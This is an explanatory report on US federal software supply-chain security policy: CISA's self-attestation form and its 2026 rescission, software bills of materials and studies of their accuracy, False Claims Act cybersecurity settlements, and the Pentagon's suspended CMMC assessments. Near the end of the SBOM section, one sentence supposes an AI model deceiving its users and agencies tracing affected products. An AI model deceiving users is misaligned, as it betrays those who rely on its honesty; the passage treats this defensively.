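| Trusted source code | It uses automated tools or similar processes to manage the security of its own code and of components from others | "good-faith effort" |
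| Provenance | It keeps records of where its code and components came from | "to the greatest extent feasible" |
| Vulnerabilities | It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a policy for dealing with them, and accepts reports of flaws from outsiders | Handles reports "in a timely fashion" |

CISA added some of the limits during public consultation. After receiving 110 comments on its first draft, it added "to the best of my knowledge", according to the Federal Register's *Secure Software Self-Attestation Common Form* (2023). The promise about provenance was still unconditional in that second draft and became subject to feasibility only in the final form. Such wording lets an honest company sign without guaranteeing perfection, but it also makes it harder to prove that a statement was false.

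The attestation can cover one product, several, or everything the supplier makes. Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, it also covers future versions until the supplier notifies agencies that its practices no longer conform.

Suppliers did not have to attest for software that predated the memorandum of 14 September 2022 until they released a major new version, such as an update from 2.5 to 3.0 but not from 2.5 to 2.6. Cloud services and other products that change continuously had no such grace period. Software written by federal agencies and open-source software that an agency downloaded directly were exempt.

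The company selling a finished product had to attest to how it managed the risks of using components made by others. Agencies did not need separate forms from the makers of those components. This put the duty on the business with a federal customer rather than on, say, a volunteer who maintains a free software library.

A supplier that could not attest to everything could instead give the agency a plan for fixing the gaps. For example, a company whose old build server did not support multi-factor authentication would identify the gap, describe how it limited the risk, perhaps by restricting who could reach the server, and give dates for replacing it. If the agency was satisfied, it could keep using the product while it asked OMB for an extension. If it was not satisfied, or did not ask OMB, it had to stop using the product.

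Instead of the signed statement, suppliers could submit an assessment by an outside assessor that FedRAMP recognized or an agency official had approved in writing. The assessment had to cover every element of the form. M-22-18 let agencies require one for critical products. It was otherwise optional, and unless its executives were nervous about signing, a company had little reason to pay for an assessment when a signed statement was enough.

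### Checking one statement

To prove the statement about multi-factor authentication, for example, a supplier would need a complete list of the systems it uses to write, store, build and sign its software. It could then export each system's access settings to show that every user, including administrators and outside contractors, must log in with a second factor in addition to a password. Login records from the past few months would show whether the settings worked in practice. An assessor could also try logging in with only a password.

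A single login record could disprove the statement if it showed an administrator reaching the build server with just a password. The supplier might still reply that one lapse is compatible with "consistent use", or that the server was not "relevant" to the product. The form also does not specify how a company should protect automated accounts. A program that starts a build every night cannot enter a code from a phone, so its account needs some other protection.

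The statement about provenance is even harder to disprove, because a supplier with poor records can argue that better ones were not feasible. But a commentary for Federal News Network points out that any supplier attesting to the SSDF must hold provenance data for each release, and argues that agencies should ask for it. It also warns OMB against letting CISA measure success by the number of PDF forms.

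Suppliers did not have to submit supporting evidence with the attestation form, although M-22-18 allowed agencies to request it. For higher-risk purchases, NIST suggested that agencies collect more detailed technical records and monitor whether suppliers kept their commitments. These checks would bring back much of the work that attestation was meant to avoid.

Even if every statement on the form were true, that would not rule out another attack like the one on SolarWinds. A company can lock down its build system, watch it closely and still miss a skilled intruder. It could check for tampering more directly by building the same source code on a second, independent system and comparing the two programs, but the form does not expressly require this.

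### A cheap form and no count of how many

CISA first estimated the cost of the attestation paperwork in an April 2023 Federal Register notice, which covered only the Department of Homeland Security's suppliers. It assumed that a first submission would take a software tester three hours and a chief information security officer 20 minutes, at a cost of about $263. With 2,689 first submissions and 1,345 resubmissions a year, the annual total was $923,623. The department had taken the three-hour figure from a form about telecommunications and video surveillance equipment.

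By November CISA had raised the estimate to $13.3 million a year. It now expected 16,688 suppliers to make three initial submissions each. At 3 hours and 20 minutes per submission, that is about 167,000 hours, but the Federal Register notice lists 83,432, with no explanation for the difference.

The notice also includes time for 14,105 suppliers to write plans for practices they could not yet attest to. That is 85% of the number making initial submissions, so CISA apparently expected most suppliers to fall short on at least one practice.

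Per supplier, these sums are small next to the cost of a FedRAMP authorization, but they cover only filling in forms and writing plans. A company that had to install new access controls or reorganize its build system would spend far more. The first estimate also left out legal fees. Many executives would want to consult a lawyer before signing, because a willfully false statement can be a crime and might also lead to a suit under the False Claims Act.

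Suppliers could upload attestation forms to a central repository from 18 March 2024 (CISA, *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live*, 2024). In May, CISA's supply chain leader, Shon Lyublanovits, described the rollout as "crawl, walk, run" (Inside Cybersecurity, *CISA seeks feedback on final common form for secure software self-attestation*, 2024).

Neither CISA nor OMB appears to have published how many forms suppliers filed or what share of federal software those forms covered. CISA's repository for the forms is closed to the public, according to its entry in the government's data catalogue, *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*. Its total would be incomplete anyway, because the Department of the Interior tells suppliers to email it their forms instead of using the repository, according to the department's *Secure Software Development Attestation*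 page. OMB had committed to start collecting figures by June 2024 on products that fell short and on the extensions and waivers in place, but it does not seem to have released any.

In an April 2025 audit report, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that Defense Department officials did not consistently collect attestations from outside software suppliers. The finding does not show how many attestations were missing, but it suggests that suppliers could sometimes sell to the government's largest buyer without signing one.

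### A plan to check the forms

Four days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which would have made attestation much more like an audit. The order (Federal Register, 2025) notes that some suppliers promised to follow security practices yet left well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities in their products. Suppliers would send CISA a machine-readable attestation, supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and continuously test a sample against the evidence.

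A supplier whose evidence was insufficient would have a chance to respond. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would then publish the result, naming the supplier and the software version. The order encouraged the director to refer failures to the Attorney General.

This design addressed the main weakness of a signed statement without requiring CISA to check every supplier, because each one would know that it might be checked. Publication would also have given other customers information they could not get from the closed repository. The evidence was to be "high-level", however, and a written policy on multi-factor authentication proves much less than login records do. The order also acknowledged that secure development practices are not enough against determined state hackers, and directed NIST to extend the SSDF to the delivery of software and the security of the software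 itself.

CISA never began this checking. The order made it depend on new contract language in the FAR, which the FAR Council had not adopted when President Trump removed the whole plan on 6 June 2025. His Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), kept the update to the SSDF. In the accompanying fact sheet, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, the administration objected to "micromanaging" technical decisions that departments could make better. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes Trump's order as a break with earlier administrations, which had tried to consolidate responsibility for cybersecurity at the federal level.

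The basic requirement that agencies collect attestation forms stayed in force for another seven months, but nobody would check a sample of them centrally.

### The end of the mandate

On 23 January 2026, OMB memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, rescinded M-22-18 and M-23-16. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and must develop security requirements that match their own risks. They may continue to use the Common Form. They may also require a software bill of materials in contracts, as they could under the old rules.

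OMB could do this with a two-page memorandum because no statute or FAR clause required attestation. Executive Order 14028 remained in force, including its instruction that OMB have agencies follow NIST's guidance, but OMB had always decided how to carry out that instruction.

The administration called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. "Unproven" is fair, since nobody had published evidence that attestation reduced vulnerabilities or break-ins. But OMB was supposed to collect some of the missing data, and the administration had cancelled the programme that would have tested whether the attestations were true. "Burdensome" is harder to assess, because the paperwork was cheap by the government's own estimate and the memorandum gives no figure for the other costs.

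OMB also argued that the form kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. The old rules did allow agencies to ask for more evidence or an outside assessment when a product was critical. But an office with few security specialists may have spent its time collecting signatures for every product instead of examining the most critical ones. The memorandum gives no examples, so it is difficult to know how often that happened.

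The complaint about hardware is correct, because M-22-18 covered firmware and the software inside devices but did not require suppliers to attest to anything about the chips or circuit boards. OMB could have added a hardware requirement without dropping the one for software. M-26-05 refers agencies to a CISA framework for listing hardware components but does not require them to use it.

Critics mostly regret the loss of a common minimum. In SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important Secure-by-Design concepts*, Tim Mackey of Black Duck, which sells software security tools, concedes that suppliers can game attestations. But he considers them the cheapest option that goes beyond taking a company's word for it, and thinks OMB should have built on them. Black Duck benefits when customers demand evidence of secure development, but the argument for a common minimum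 does not depend on that. A supplier that had to sign one form for all its federal customers had a reason to fix its practices once. If only a few agencies ask for attestations, a supplier can more easily decide that their business is not worth the expense.

Suppliers may not save much work either. The form was one of the few cybersecurity requirements that were the same across all agencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), and companies will now have to track requirements by agency or even by contract. The old system was never fully uniform, however, which somewhat weakens this objection. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that some agencies were already using modified versions of the form. A company could satisfy the standard version and still be unable to sign a modified one.

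### Requests since the rescission

No agency or outside group seems to have published a survey of what agencies have required since January 2026, and M-26-05 does not require agencies to report this. Lawyers writing soon after the rescission largely agreed on what suppliers should do. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised suppliers to keep expecting the Common Form and variations of it. Covington, another law firm, wrote on its blog Inside Government Contracts that it was uncertain whether, and how quickly, agencies would develop their own processes.

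The form may still be in use even though the mandate has ended. In July 2026 NASA SEWP, which runs contracts that other agencies use to buy technology, still had a web page that "highly encouraged" agencies to use the form. The page also described M-22-18 as if it were in force, so the page may be out of date. The version of the form in GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024) has paperwork clearance until 31 March 2027.

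## Software bills of materials

Suppliers used the attestation form to vouch for how they develop software. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product, like the ingredients on a food label. Most programs contain a lot of code from components that the seller did not write, and those components often contain others.

Suppose an agency buys a case-management program called Caseload. A simplified SBOM for it might contain three entries:

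| Component | Version | Supplier | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrintWell, a report generator | 3.1 | PrintWell Inc. | Caseload |
| log4j-core, which keeps a log of events | 2.14.1 | Apache Software Foundation | PrintWell |
| jackson-databind, which converts data between formats | 2.13.0 | FasterXML | Caseload |

Caseload and PrintWell are invented, but the other two components are real and widely used. Log4j-core came with PrintWell. The company that makes Caseload didn't choose it, and Caseload's developers may not know they ship it.

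Real SBOMs are much longer files, meant for software to process. Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, collected 620 SBOMs from open-source projects and found a median of 93 components. Entries usually include a standard identifier that a program can use to look up the component in databases of known flaws.

### The day of Log4Shell

Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging library, became public in December 2021. It let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to log a specially written line of text. More than 10 million software projects contained the library as a hidden dependency, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

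An agency with an SBOM for every product could have searched the SBOMs that morning for vulnerable versions of log4j-core and found Caseload. It would then have checked which of its servers ran Caseload, disconnected any that outsiders could reach, and asked the supplier for a fix. Without SBOMs, it would have had to scan its machines or write to every supplier and wait for replies.

A similar problem at a hospital helped start the government's work on SBOMs. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) began bringing software makers and users together to discuss them in 2018. A speaker at an NTIA meeting recalled that the hospital had been warned about a flaw in a component called JBoss, but could not tell whether it used JBoss or where. The aim was to narrow 10,000 devices to perhaps 20 that might be affected.

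A search that finds nothing is also useful because the agency can move on to other work, but this is safe only if the SBOM is complete.

### Whether the flaw matters

Caseload contains Log4j, but an attacker may be unable to exploit it there, for example because PrintWell never runs the vulnerable code. The supplier can explain this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which gives the status of one flaw in one product. The supplier might first report that it is investigating, and later that the product is "affected" or "not affected". Suppliers usually keep VEX statements separate from the SBOM because the contents of a released version stay the same while knowledge of its flaws changes.

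Scanning SBOMs for vulnerabilities can produce many false alarms, even when the SBOMs are accurate. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran two scanners on accurate SBOMs and checked the resulting alerts by hand. Of 113 alerts for 16 open-source projects, only 9 were real. One Ruby project received ten alerts about a large library but used none of the library's vulnerable modules. Checking whether each program actually called the vulnerable functions cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all 9 real ones. The sample is small and contains only projects with fewer than 20 alerts, so the share of false alarms could be quite different elsewhere.

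A VEX can spare customers this work, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it communicates the supplier's conclusion without verifying it. The buyer is again relying on the supplier's word, and a supplier that declares its product "not affected" avoids the cost of a patch.

### From seven fields to seventeen

Executive Order 14028 gave the Commerce Department 60 days to define the minimum contents of an SBOM. The US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set out seven data fields and rules for producing and sharing the lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with the NSA, the FBI and foreign cybersecurity agencies, replaced it in July 2026.

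| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | Seven: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the SBOM, timestamp | Seventeen, including each component's licence and digital fingerprint, the tool that made the SBOM, and its author's digital signature |
| Depth | At least the top-level components | All components, at every level |
| Missing information | Authors mark where they do not know a component's dependencies | Authors also say whether they are withholding information |
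| Formats | SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags | Widely used open formats, currently SPDX and CycloneDX |
| Mistakes | Buyers tolerate occasional honest errors | Authors correct errors promptly, and buyers may consider errors when judging risk |

The change in depth matters most. Under the 2021 minimum, Caseload's SBOM could have listed PrintWell and left out the Log4j inside it, so a search for Log4j would have found nothing. The SBOM's author would have had to mark PrintWell's contents as unknown, and a careful agency could then have asked about them.

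The new signature shows who made the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are correct. CISA leaves checks of accuracy and completeness out of scope, though it suggests buyers can find unlisted components with tools that analyse the finished program.

### What the government required

A supplier to a civilian agency generally had to provide an SBOM only if its contract required one, although academic papers, including the one by Novikov and colleagues, often say that the US government made SBOMs mandatory for its suppliers. OMB's 2022 memorandum and M-26-05 both let each agency decide whether to require SBOMs. The 2021 and 2026 minimum elements both state that they create no new requirements, and CISA's *Request for Comment on 2025 Minimum Elements* (2025) called the draft revision "voluntary guidance".

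Some programmes do require more. Contractors for Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, will need to prepare detailed bills of materials covering their whole supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will go much further, requiring makers of software and connected products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation from December 2027, whoever the customer is.

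### Different tools, different lists

Suppliers generate SBOMs with automatic tools, which often disagree. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues ran four of these tools on 10,000 popular projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub's own tool always left out the supplier, so none of its SBOMs contained all seven of the 2021 fields.

To measure accuracy, the researchers worked out the actual components of 600 of these projects, 200 in each of three programming languages. The table shows the average share of those components that each tool found.

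| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |

The tools also listed components that were not in the software. Microsoft's tool did best on Python, but on average more than half of its entries did not match the reference list.

Some of the low scores reflect disagreement about which components belong in an SBOM, a question the SBOM standards do not settle. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects. Trivy found 33% of the components, Syft 44% and cdxgen 99%. Trivy and Syft often leave out components that developers use only to write and test the software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components of the working program and none of the 4,930 development components. That may suit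 a customer who only runs the program, but attackers have also used development components to get into software.

SBOM tools also record versions differently, which makes searching harder. For one component, Trivy gave the version as 0.1.3, cdxgen gave a 40-character code, and Syft gave a download address. An agency searching for version 0.1.3 would have found it in only one of the three SBOMs.

Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy. They blame most of the disagreement on poor input and recommend using lock files, which record the exact version of every component a project installs. With lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, Syft and Trivy produced identical, correct lists. Without a lock file, both tools found only 5 components in Gym, a Python library from OpenAI whose project file named 15. After the researchers created one, both found 32.

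Lock files help SBOM tools find components, but the tools may still miss some. Prado and colleagues also tested 1,276 Rust projects with lock files and found that Trivy missed 16% of components on average. When they removed the lock files, Trivy and Syft produced empty SBOMs, which a careless buyer could take to mean that a product has no outside components.

All these studies used open-source projects, and in most of them the researchers generated the SBOMs themselves. A commercial supplier has its own build records and might produce better SBOMs. Novikov and colleagues collected 620 SBOMs from the projects themselves. These scored 7.07 out of 10 on average, although 22% of the listed components had no licence information. The score mainly measures whether an SBOM is properly filled in, so one that lists the wrong components could still score well.

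The disagreements also affect security decisions. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable components in the same application. In November 2024, CISA was working with Carnegie Mellon University to study why SBOMs differ (Livesay, 2024, *CISA, Carnegie Mellon launch SBOM harmonization project comparing transparency processes*). CISA's 2026 statement that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate" therefore seems premature.

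### Supplying SBOMs and reading them

Estimates of SBOM adoption vary widely by source. ReversingLabs' *SBOM-a-rama* repeats a figure from Sonatype, which sells SBOM tools, that three quarters of large US and British companies have implemented SBOMs, which could mean anything from trying a tool to sending every customer a list. Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 open-source projects, most of them popular, and found SBOMs made for a practical security or legal purpose in only 152, or 0.6%. Neither figure measures how many federal suppliers provide SBOMs. TechTarget reported in 2024 that some suppliers, such as the software company Splunk, were delivering them regularly.

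There is much less evidence that agencies read the SBOMs they receive, and unread SBOMs burden suppliers without benefiting the agency. Small groups in the Army began experimenting with contract language on SBOMs after the 2021 order, but a contract clause shows only that an agency asked for one. To use SBOMs, the agency also needs software that can store and search thousands of them, a current record of where each product is installed, and staff to follow up on the results.

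### The 2022 defence bill

In 2022 the House passed a defence authorization bill that would have required the Department of Homeland Security's software contractors to supply an SBOM and certify that every item on it was free of known vulnerabilities, but the requirement did not become law.

Technology trade groups asked Congress to remove the section. They argued that the tools and standards were immature and that agencies were not ready to use the information. Critics also thought the certification was unrealistic, because almost any large product contains some component with a known flaw, even if the flaw is harmless in that product. But the bill did allow a supplier to report a known flaw along with a plan to deal with it.

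The main reply to the complaint about immaturity was that waiting would not fix it. The US Department of Commerce had already argued in 2021 that "starting today is better than waiting for perfection". CISA now says that tools have improved greatly in response to growing adoption, which supports this view. But the studies of 2025 and 2026 show that the trade groups were partly right about quality. A requirement in 2022 would probably have produced many unreliable SBOMs and more pressure to improve them.

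Congress left the section out of the final act in December 2022.

### Medical devices

That same month, Congress required SBOMs for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. When applying to sell a device, the maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The maker must also have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information, and said it would generally start doing so in October 2023.

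The FDA's requirement is much stronger than a procurement rule. A software company can refuse an agency's request and still sell to everyone else, but a device maker needs the FDA's permission to sell to any American hospital. The requirement is also in a statute, so a new administration cannot cancel it with a memorandum.

But the law requires the maker to give the SBOM to the FDA, not to the hospital. A hospital like the one with JBoss still has to get the list from the maker, and it may have many older devices that the law does not cover. The lists are also inconsistent and need work before anyone can compare them. The FDA has paid the research organization MITRE to study this problem in *Data Normalization Challenges and Mitigations in Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Processing* (2024) and *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Data Normalization*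 (2026).

### Disclosure without a judgement of quality

An SBOM does not rate a product's quality. Even the number of known flaws in the product's components is a poor measure, because a component with many published flaws may simply have had more researchers looking at it. An SBOM also does not reveal mistakes in the supplier's own code, and it would not have exposed the back door in SolarWinds's Orion.

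Disclosure can let people other than the supplier make some of the judgements about security. A buyer can see that a product relies on a component its maker abandoned years ago, without trusting the supplier's opinion of its own security. Suppliers who know that customers will look have a reason to replace such components. This addresses a small part of Akerlof's problem by making one aspect of hidden quality visible.

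In the tests by Bhuiyan and colleagues, Trivy's SBOMs led to the fewest vulnerability reports for nearly every language, partly because they listed the fewest components. A supplier may therefore have an incentive to use a less thorough tool, since this can make its product look safer. To prevent this, buyers need to check the accuracy of SBOMs at least occasionally.

Governments are now extending the idea to AI. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published voluntary minimum elements for AI bills of materials. According to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), they cover models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and other dependencies. These items mostly describe where a system came from and give little information about how it behaves. But if researchers found that a model deceived its users, an agency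 could search its AI bills of materials for every product built on that model, as it would search for Log4j.

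## Checking the supplier's word: the False Claims Act and the Pentagon's CMMC programme

Most federal security rules let suppliers judge their own compliance. The government discourages false answers mainly through the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from suppliers that lie to get paid. For years, the Defense Department relied on the Act while contractors graded the security of their own networks. It then decided to require outside assessments as well, under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, but suspended that requirement in July 2026, four months before it was due to take effect.

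### How a false statement becomes a liability

To win a False Claims Act case, the government generally has to prove that the supplier's statement was false, that the supplier knew it was false, and that the statement was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. An honest mistake is not enough, but an executive who signs a security form without asking anyone whether it is true may well be reckless.

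The leading case on materiality is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, a 2016 Supreme Court decision. A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for care by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Court held that a bill can be false because of what it leaves out, if the omission makes the rest misleading. But it called the standard for materiality "demanding". Labelling a requirement in a contract as a condition of payment helps the government's case but does not settle it. If an agency pays in full despite knowing that a supplier has violated a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

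An agency that tolerates poor security can therefore weaken its own case. If officials know that most contractors fall short of a standard and keep paying them, a contractor can argue that the standard never mattered. The government might reply that it did not know this particular contractor fell short.

A supplier that loses a False Claims Act case must pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. If an agency pays $1 million for software that it would have valued at $800,000 had it known about the poor security, the loss is $200,000. The supplier then owes $600,000 plus penalties, and a whistleblower would typically receive at least $90,000. The $800,000 figure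 is hard to establish because insecure software may work well until someone attacks it.

### Illumina and Georgia Tech

Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million over the security of machines it had sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. Its customers included NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Because the case concerned a product, it is a closer precedent for software suppliers than cases about a company's own network.

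The government alleged that Illumina had no adequate programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the machines' software and did not properly support its product security staff. It also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards, including some from NIST. Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, brought the lawsuit and received $1.9 million, or 19% of the settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. Illumina denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*.

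Two months later, Georgia Tech's research arm agreed to pay $875,000 in a case about the university's own computers. Its Astrolavos Lab did sensitive cyber-defence research for the Pentagon. The government alleged that the lab had no security plan until at least February 2020 and ran no antivirus software until December 2021.

The university had also sent the Pentagon a security score of 98 out of 110, supposedly for the whole campus. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, there was no campus-wide computer system, and the score described a "fictitious" environment that handled no defence information. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, filed the suit and received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement.

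The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) reports Craig and Koza's claim that "star quarterback" researchers could get around rules they found burdensome. They accused the university of failures that could have affected hundreds of defence contracts. The government focused mainly on the one lab, according to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025), perhaps because it is easier to prove that a lab had no antivirus software than that a whole university neglected security. Georgia Tech denied the allegations and did not admit liability. The payment was smaller than observers had expected, and less than the $1.25 million Pennsylvania State University paid in an earlier settlement, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025).

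No court ruled on the facts in either case, so the allegations remain unproven.

### What someone has to be able to show

The Justice Department did not allege in either announcement that anyone had broken into the systems. The Act punishes false statements, so the government does not need to prove a breach, as Suarez and Mieczkowski (2025) point out in *Government Contractors Face Rising Risk*. A breach alone would not prove that a company made a false statement, because hackers sometimes get into companies that have followed all the rules.

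The government does need someone who can show that the statement was false when the supplier made it. In both cases that person was a former employee. Georgia Tech's security staff could know whether antivirus software was running and whether the network behind the score existed. A director at Illumina was well placed to see how the company handled product security. A customer would have had trouble finding out any of this, and an outside auditor could have done so only with access to the supplier's records and staff.

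The Act therefore does little in the many cases where, as Anderson and Moore noted, even the vendor does not know how secure its software is.

Cybersecurity cases are still a small part of False Claims Act enforcement. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, up from 980 the year before. Both figures are records. The dollar total, however, includes judgments under appeal, among them one for $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. More than $5.7 billion came from health care. Cybersecurity settlements brought in just over $52 million, less than 1% of the total but triple the previous year's amount, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries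 for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Illumina paid almost a fifth of that $52 million, so the increase may reflect a few large cases rather than a trend.

The threat of a lawsuit also gives suppliers a reason to promise as little as possible. A cautious lawyer will change "we encrypt all data" to "we encrypt data where appropriate", which is almost impossible to prove false. CISA's attestation form gained several such limits before agencies began using it.

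Vague wording does not fully protect a supplier, because under *Escobar* a statement can be misleading if it hides a serious violation. The government can also write a specific statement itself and refuse to buy from anyone who will not sign it. Such a statement might say that every computer in a lab runs antivirus software, which is either true or false. But specific statements cover only what the government thought to include.

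### Contractors grading themselves

Since 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors to protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, by following a NIST standard called SP 800-171. Such information might include technical drawings for a weapon part. The standard has 110 requirements, on subjects such as staff training and two-factor authentication. A contractor scores itself by starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, depending on their importance.

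For eight years the government largely took contractors' word that they complied, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Audits found serious weaknesses. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten were violating the standard. The sample was too small to estimate how common violations were, but the result gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt the scores contractors reported.

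The Pentagon announced the first version of CMMC in 2019. Critics found it expensive and complicated, so the final 2024 version has fewer levels and relies more on self-assessment.

| Level | Contractors it covers | What they must do | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with basic non-public contract information | Follow simple practices listed in a FAR clause | The contractor |
| 2 | Those with controlled unclassified information | Meet NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or, for more sensitive information, an outside assessor |
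| 3 | Those on high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Add further controls from a second NIST standard | The government |

CMMC changed who checks compliance and also limited contractors' ability to postpone required controls. Under the earlier rules, a contractor could list many missing controls in a plan and promise to add them later. CMMC allows this only for a limited set of controls and gives contractors 180 days to finish, according to Ramish and Prince (2026) in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*.

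An outside assessor reads the contractor's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected security measures. At Georgia Tech's lab, checking a few machines for antivirus software would have settled one of the government's main allegations. A certificate generally lasts three years, so even an accurate assessment can become outdated.

### Too few assessors

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I, which began on 10 November 2025, put CMMC requirements into contracts but let contractors assess themselves. Phase II would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026. Level 3 reviews would have followed in 2027, and CMMC would have applied to all relevant contracts from November 2028.

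By late 2025 the programme had only 92 approved assessment organizations, with 633 certified assessors between them. GAO warned that the Pentagon had not shown that this was enough. More than 100,000 companies would have needed an outside assessment, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each company needed one every three years, each organization would have had to complete about 360 a year. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told reporters that the numbers did not add up.

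The phases would have spread out the demand, and the department had expected the assessment industry to grow in the meantime. Otherwise it would probably have had to issue many waivers. GAO thought relying on waivers would undermine the programme's purpose. Agencies had already weakened the Orange Book by waiving its requirements.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later milestones. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's new name, says that self-assessments remain mandatory and that the government will assess selected contractors itself. Contractors must still meet the NIST standard and affirm that they do.

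The suspension makes the False Claims Act more important, as Ramish and Prince note, because a contractor that overstates its compliance in an affirmation risks a lawsuit. In June 2026 an Alabama defence contractor agreed to pay $507,144 over cybersecurity violations, according to the compliance company RSI Security.

Self-assessment does not seem to have become much more reliable. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' scores have reached a record high, but that contractors doubt the scores are accurate. Two industry surveys in August found that contractors' confidence was rising faster than their ability to prove compliance, according to *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026). The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products or services,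 so they benefit if contractors worry about proving compliance.

### Does certification drive out small suppliers?

The Pentagon's main reason for the suspension was the burden on small companies. Kelly Loeffler, who heads the Small Business Administration, called CMMC an "untenable barrier". The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, with roughly $31,000 going to the assessors and most of the rest to preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration estimated that the total could reach about $594,000.

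The estimates differ so much largely because the Pentagon left out the cost of the security controls. It assumed that contractors already had them, since they had been required to install them since 2017. A contractor that must spend hundreds of thousands of dollars before it can pass an assessment has probably not been meeting that requirement. The suspension leaves the requirement in place. It saves a compliant contractor the cost of the assessment, but it also lets a contractor that has been overstating its score put off the much larger cost of installing the controls.

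Contractors' comments support this distinction. The department's internal summaries covered 997 responses to its request for comment on CMMC, 509 of them from the defence industry. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which relays an investigation by Federal News Network, reports that many respondents complained about software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the price of outside assessments. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, but its account matches the gap between the official estimates.

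The objection is stronger for companies that have never sold to the Pentagon, because they have not broken any promise. They may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before they can bid, while established contractors already have both. FedRAMP created a similar advantage for companies that already had federal customers. Large contractors made the problem worse by demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors that handled no controlled information, in case they had to share some with those subcontractors later.

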